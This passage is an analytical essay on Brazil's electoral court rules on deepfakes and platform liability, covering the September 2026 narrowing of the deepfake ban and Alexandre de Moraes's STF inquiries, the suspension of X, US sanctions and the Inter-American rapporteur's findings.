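The March resolution did not change the definition of a deepfake. Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treated similar things differently, because generative AI can now produce content without source footage that once required a deepfake. A campaign could not easily tell whether it had made AI content, which the rules allow if labelled, or a deepfake, which they forbid.

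For a time the TSE seemed to favour the literal reading. A judgment of the TSE (2026) concerned Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, who posted a video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift and other celebrities appeared to endorse him. Leitão's lawyers called it crude and obviously humorous, and the regional court had found no offence. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the rapporteur, had reinstated a fine of R$15,000 and defended that decision in his vote. He described the ban as "objective", meaning that nobody had to show the video could deceive voters.

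Another video then divided the court. It was shown at the convention where the Liberal Party (PL) made Flávio Bolsonaro its presidential candidate, and it used AI to reproduce his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing him. Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reports that the case set Moraes, at the STF, against Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president. Fonseca's *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições* (2026) reports that Justice André Mendonça proposed narrowing the ban to cover only audio or video realistic enough to seem authentic.

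The TSE adopted a test of this kind on 1 September. According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), content now counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a real recording and is intended to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements. The court also voted five to two to confine the ban to campaign advertising. By four to three, it refused an urgent order against the Bolsonaro video. It ruled by the same margin that streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the case could affect more than 50 others, including some about simulated endorsements and invented polls.

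A satirical video that reached the TSE that August shows the practical difference. Federal deputy Lindbergh Farias had posted it. It showed "Lula's team" beating its opponents in a football match, with lifelike images of President Lula, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption linked the Bolsonaro family to militias, and the video had no clear AI label.

Under the 2024 text, the video breaks the labelling rule. It is probably also a deepfake, because it uses synthetic images of living people to help one side and harm the other. If so, adding a label would not make it lawful. During the election period, a platform that left it up could be liable under Article 9-E even without a court order.

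Under the September test, the missing label is still a breach. It is now unclear whether the video is a deepfake, because the faces look real but few people would mistake the match for a recording of an actual event. The video would probably be lawful if it had a label.

The TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) had already come close to that result. Mendonça ordered the post's removal within 24 hours but let Farias repost it with a label, which makes little sense if the video was a banned deepfake. He refused to order that copies be blocked automatically or that other platforms be warned, because these measures could also catch legitimate criticism and journalism. The court unanimously upheld his order. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but would have applied the deepfake ban too. In his view, putting invented words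 in somebody's mouth is false in itself, and voters should decide based on what people really said.

His approach is easier to predict, because "realistic enough" is a matter of degree and the judges in Icatu and Santa Luzia had already judged crude editing very differently. The September test therefore narrows the ban but leaves it nearly as vague. It still protects free speech better, because a labelled cartoon or an obvious parody no longer counts as a deepfake just because it shows a real person. It also gives the 72-hour ban a clearer purpose, which is to stop even labelled and unrealistic material when there is little time to correct it. But the limit to campaign advertising is hard to reconcile with Article 3-C, which extends the deepfake ban to political content outside the campaign.

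For platforms, the ruling narrows one part of Article 9-E but leaves "gravely decontextualised" and "immediate" unchanged. Rulings from August and September also cannot establish how platforms behaved around the October vote. The 2026 resolution might eventually help provide such evidence, because platforms that sell political promotion must now draw up compliance plans with measurable indicators. Boselli and colleagues note that the resolution does not clearly require platforms to publish these plans, and that a company that stops selling political promotion, as Google did in 2024, does not have to write one.

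## What do Alexandre de Moraes's orders have to do with the resolution?

The orders that made Alexandre de Moraes famous, which blocked accounts and for a time the whole of X, came mostly from criminal inquiries at the STF. They have a different legal basis from the 2024 resolution, and many are older than it. Critics often treat the resolution as one more of his acts, and he did have a part in it. He presided over the TSE when it adopted the text, and he appointed Cármen Lúcia, who drafted it.

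The powers also work differently. In an STF inquiry, a judge's order names an account, and the platform must comply. Under Article 9-E, the platform has to decide for itself what to delete, without waiting for a court order. One can reasonably object to both powers, but harsh orders from a judge are not evidence that platforms delete too much without orders.

### The inquiries at the STF

In March 2019 the STF's president opened Inquiry 4.781, known as the "fake news inquiry", into false reports, slander and threats against the court, its members and their families. The *Relatório Especial sobre a Situação de Liberdade de Expressão no Brasil* (2025) describes this and later inquiries, with dates. Pedro Vaca wrote it when he was special rapporteur for freedom of expression at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (CIDH), a body of the Organization of American States (OAS).

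The inquiry's legal basis was Article 43 of the STF's internal rules, which covers crimes committed on the court's premises. The court's president gave the case to Moraes without the usual random draw. A month later, the STF ordered a magazine to take down an article about possible links between a justice and a construction company or be fined R$100,000 a day. Journalists, lawyers and political parties called this censorship, and Moraes reversed the order within days.

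In 2019 the head of the federal prosecution service asked the STF to close the inquiry, and in 2020 the next head, Augusto Aras, complained that its subject kept changing to reach new facts and people. The full court nevertheless upheld the inquiry in June 2020, in a case called ADPF 572. According to the leading opinion, internet crimes have no fixed location and the STF has jurisdiction over the whole country, so its "premises" could extend to posts online. This reading stretches a rule about a building a long way, and Vaca notes that it is still controversial in Brazil.

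More inquiries followed, into demonstrations calling for military intervention, organised attacks on democratic institutions and, from January 2023, the financing and planning of the riot in Brasília. Prosecutors requested most of them, but Moraes opened one in July 2021 on his own initiative. He received them all because the STF assigns related cases to the judge who has the first one. Acting alone, he could suspend accounts, ban people from social media, order their detention or forbid them to give interviews. The government told Vaca that the full court later reviewed some of these measures.

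### Two roles during the 2022 election

From August 2022, Moraes both led the STF inquiries and presided over the TSE. That month, as an STF justice, he suspended the accounts of businessmen under investigation over messages about a coup. In October, as the TSE's president, he was rapporteur of the 2022 resolution at issue in ADI 7261. The TSE's removal orders in that campaign were therefore based on electoral law, while the STF's orders were based on criminal procedure.

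In August 2024 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published messages suggesting that Moraes had not kept his roles at the TSE and the STF separate. It said in its headline that he had used the TSE outside normal procedure to investigate Bolsonaro's supporters for the STF. According to the CIDH's summary, his staff had informally asked investigating bodies to include particular people and posts, some of them by journalists, so that he could issue orders. His office replied that every procedure was official, regular and documented.

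These messages are the best evidence for connecting Moraes's orders to the resolution. If Folha's account is right, staff at the electoral court (TSE) supplied material for a criminal inquiry run by their own president. But the messages date from 2022 and 2023, before the resolution existed, and are about collecting evidence. They are a reason to distrust how Moraes used the TSE, and only indirectly Article 9-E.

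### The suspension of X

The dispute with X was about accounts, not AI. In April 2024 its owner, Elon Musk, threatened to stop obeying Moraes's blocking orders. Moraes fined the company in June and again in August, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Attack on Free Speech Abroad* (2026). X then closed its operations in Brazil and moved its staff out of the country, as Fox Business' *House GOP bill aims to stop US taxpayer dollars* reported.

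On 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil because the company had disobeyed his orders, had not paid its fines and no longer had a legal representative in the country. He also set fines for people who reached the site through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. He froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, to cover X's debts. ADF International, a legal campaign group, objected in *Social media platform “X” suspended from use in Brazil* (2024) that Starlink belonged to an entirely different company.

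A panel of five STF justices, including Moraes and Cármen Lúcia, unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September. X returned on 8 October, after paying the fines, naming a representative and blocking the accounts. The first round of the municipal elections was on 6 October, so Brazilians went without X for most of the campaign and on polling day.

The suspension of X was probably the largest restriction on online political speech during the 2024 elections, but it was not based on the 2024 resolution. X had disobeyed specific court orders, and even Article 19 of the Marco Civil did not protect platforms that did so. The case is therefore poor evidence about the resolution's rule, which applies without a court order.

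The suspension of X may still have affected how companies respond to that rule. A company that saw a competitor blocked in Brazil for almost six weeks has more reason to avoid trouble with Brazilian judges. But X was blocked because it openly defied specific orders, which is very different from leaving up a doubtful post in good faith.

### Reports and sanctions from the United States

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee made many of the STF's orders public. Its first report on Brazil published 51 orders that Moraes had issued to X, according to the committee's *Brazilian Government Forced Censorship on X* (2024). Three weeks later, the committee's *Weaponization Committee Releases New Censorship Orders from Brazil Targeting Rumble* (2024) announced another order to X and nine to the video service Rumble or its subsidiaries.

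In its third report, from April 2026, the committee argues that Moraes censors speech in the United States when he orders worldwide removals. One example is a 2020 order that Facebook block accounts globally. The report also describes users who got their accounts back only after agreeing to delete the offending posts and not repeat them. That condition is troubling even if the original post was unlawful, because it restricts what someone may say later.

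Some of the report's other evidence is weaker. It attributes two global removal orders from late 2024 to a court in São Paulo, not to Moraes. It describes his orders about Eduardo Bolsonaro, a son of the former president, as secret from their target, but the wording it quotes forbids platforms from revealing that they have preserved or handed over account data. Investigators in many countries impose that kind of secrecy. The committee's other main legal complaint is about the STF's June 2025 ruling on Article 19, not the TSE's resolution.

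In *NYT's Bad Reporting Used by GOP to Attack Brazilian Democracy*, the American magazine *Truthdig* objected that the committee's first report had judged Brazilian orders by US law and Twitter's own policies, and that many of the roughly 150 blocked accounts belonged to people under investigation over 8 January. The investigations help to explain the orders, but they do not by themselves justify blocking everything a person might post.

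In its annual human rights report, the State Department also accused Moraes of disproportionate restrictions and noted that the courts had cut millions of people off from a platform over a harassment case, according to The Rio Times' *The Trump Administration Report*. On 30 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned him under the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets people whom the US government accuses of serious human rights abuses or corruption. The Treasury accused him of arbitrary detentions and of suppressing free expression. It lifted the sanctions on 12 December 2025. The sanctions were imposed under US law over his work at the STF, not over the TSE's rules on AI.

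The argument continued at the OAS in 2026. In August, the United States and Brazil clashed there over the choice of a special rapporteur for freedom of expression (Gazeta do Povo, *EUA e Brasil entram em choque na OEA por escolha de relator*, 2026). In September, a US congressman cited Moraes when asking the organisation to act on free speech in Brazil (Jornal de Brasília, *Deputado americano cita Moraes e pede ação da OEA*, 2026).

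### Can the orders predict how judges will use the resolution?

Critics can accept all these legal distinctions and still see a pattern. The STF read a rule about its premises as covering the internet, and an inquiry that began with threats against the court grew to cover much more. Critics can therefore doubt that judges will read "gravely decontextualised" narrowly. Reason Foundation's *How Brazil's X ban signals growing control over online free speech* warns that discretionary censorship often becomes normal in times of crisis. It points out that the STF had also banned Rumble and Telegram because each failed to block one user, the blogger Allan dos Santos. Corrêa, in *Towards a Permanent State of Exception*, describes the court's overreach as the start of a lasting emergency regime.

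The overlap between the two courts strengthens this argument, because a company or candidate who doubts that the TSE can overrule Congress must take the question to a court that includes justices who helped write the rule. Moraes enforced the 2022 resolution as the TSE's president and then voted at the STF to uphold it. Cármen Lúcia drafted the 2024 resolution and could also hear a challenge to it. However, the Constitution requires this overlap, and the justices who sit on both courts are a minority of the STF's eleven members.

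The court's defenders first point to the threat to democracy. Bolsonaro's supporters disputed the 2022 result, camped outside army barracks and, on 8 January 2023, attacked the buildings of Congress, the presidency and the STF. By January 2025, CIDH reports, the STF had convicted 371 people and another 527 had reached agreements with prosecutors. Many Brazilians also believed that the police and prosecutors had failed to act earlier, which left the court to do so. Before Vaca's visit, nine organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the investigative journalists' association Abraji, warned him in ARTIGO 19's *Carta Conjunta de organizações da sociedade civil brasileira* (2025) that anti-democratic forces were using free speech as a tool.

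The defenders add that Moraes did not act alone. The full STF upheld the first inquiry and the 2022 resolution, and a panel upheld the suspension of X within three days. This answers the charge that he was a rogue judge. It answers the charge of concentrated power less fully, because he sat on both bodies and a blocked account stays blocked until the review takes place.

The resolution is also more transparent than the inquiries, because the TSE must publish its removal decisions in the repository, while the public learned of many STF orders through leaks and the House committee. However, the repository was slow to fill and does not cover the STF's orders.

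Freedom House's *Brazil* attributes the TSE's content rules, which it calls "controversial", to Congress's failure to regulate platforms. It also found that internet freedom in Brazil had improved slightly over the period it reviewed.

### What the Inter-American rapporteur found

Vaca visited Brazil in February 2025 at the government's invitation and met officials, opposition politicians, journalists, platforms and people whose accounts judges had restricted. He found strong democratic institutions, free and fair elections and working checks and balances. He accepted that there had been an attempted coup and deliberate attempts to discredit the 2022 result, and that the STF had played a fundamental part in the response. He also observed that some of those who complain most about censorship try to silence their own opponents.

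Vaca warned that a temporary remedy could become permanent and give a future authoritarian government useful precedents. He argued that restrictions in such a crisis must comply more strictly with international standards, whereas defenders often cite the gravity of the attacks as a reason to relax the usual limits. He did not rule on individual orders, which Brazilian courts must examine before the Inter-American system can.

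He recommended that STF judges keep secrecy exceptional, put time limits on provisional restrictions and give specific reasons for them. They should normally restrict speech only in final judgments, not during an investigation. These recommendations are closely relevant to Moraes's inquiries.

Other recommendations by Vaca apply just as well to the TSE's resolution. He urged Brazil not to restrict speech on the basis of vague concepts, such as "decontextualised information", and asked for a precise definition of hate speech. He also recommended that platforms not be liable for users' posts if they have reviewed them with adequate diligence, because platforms should have to make proper efforts at moderation, not guarantee a result. The STF's "systemic failure" test comes close to this standard, unlike Article 9-E.

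Flávio Bolsonaro, then preparing to run for president, took the report as proof of persecution. Correio Braziliense's *Brasília-DF* (2025) quotes him as saying that the terms "hate speech" and "disinformation" were used to pursue predetermined targets and that Brazilian democracy was "relative". Vaca warned about vague categories but had also called Brazil a democratic state under the rule of law.

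Groups outside the right have also raised concerns about the judiciary. Transparência Brasil (2024), an anti-corruption group, published a request by rights organisations that the Commission hold a hearing on the courts' record on free expression. The organisations wanted the democratic camp to take up the subject again, and said that the far right's account left out their concerns about diversity and equality. In March 2026, ARTIGO 19's *Agenda Interamericana para a Liberdade de Expressão no Brasil* (2026) offered guidance on carrying out Vaca's recommendations. The TSE's amendments of the same month still did not define "gravely decontextualised".

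### The TSE after Moraes

Moraes left the TSE in June 2024, four months before the first elections under the resolution. Cármen Lúcia, who had drafted the rules, became the court's president and oversaw their first use. André Mendonça, who had dissented in part in ADI 7261, took Moraes's seat.

Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the STF, was the rapporteur of the March 2026 amendments, in which the TSE extended Article 9-E. This suggests that support for the article was not limited to Moraes. Nunes Marques became the TSE's president later that year, and the court narrowed the deepfake ban under him in September, so a change of judges can make a difference. But the court left the rule on platform liability in place.

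Objections to Moraes personally therefore have little bearing on the rules now in force. The objection to the TSE's structure does not depend on him and is arguably stronger now that he has left. The court's members rotate, its majorities can be as narrow as the one on the Bolsonaro video, and vague terms give each new majority wide discretion. People who trusted Cármen Lúcia to interpret "gravely decontextualised" in 2024 had to trust a court led by Nunes Marques to do so in 2026, when a son of Jair Bolsonaro, the president who had appointed him, was running for president.
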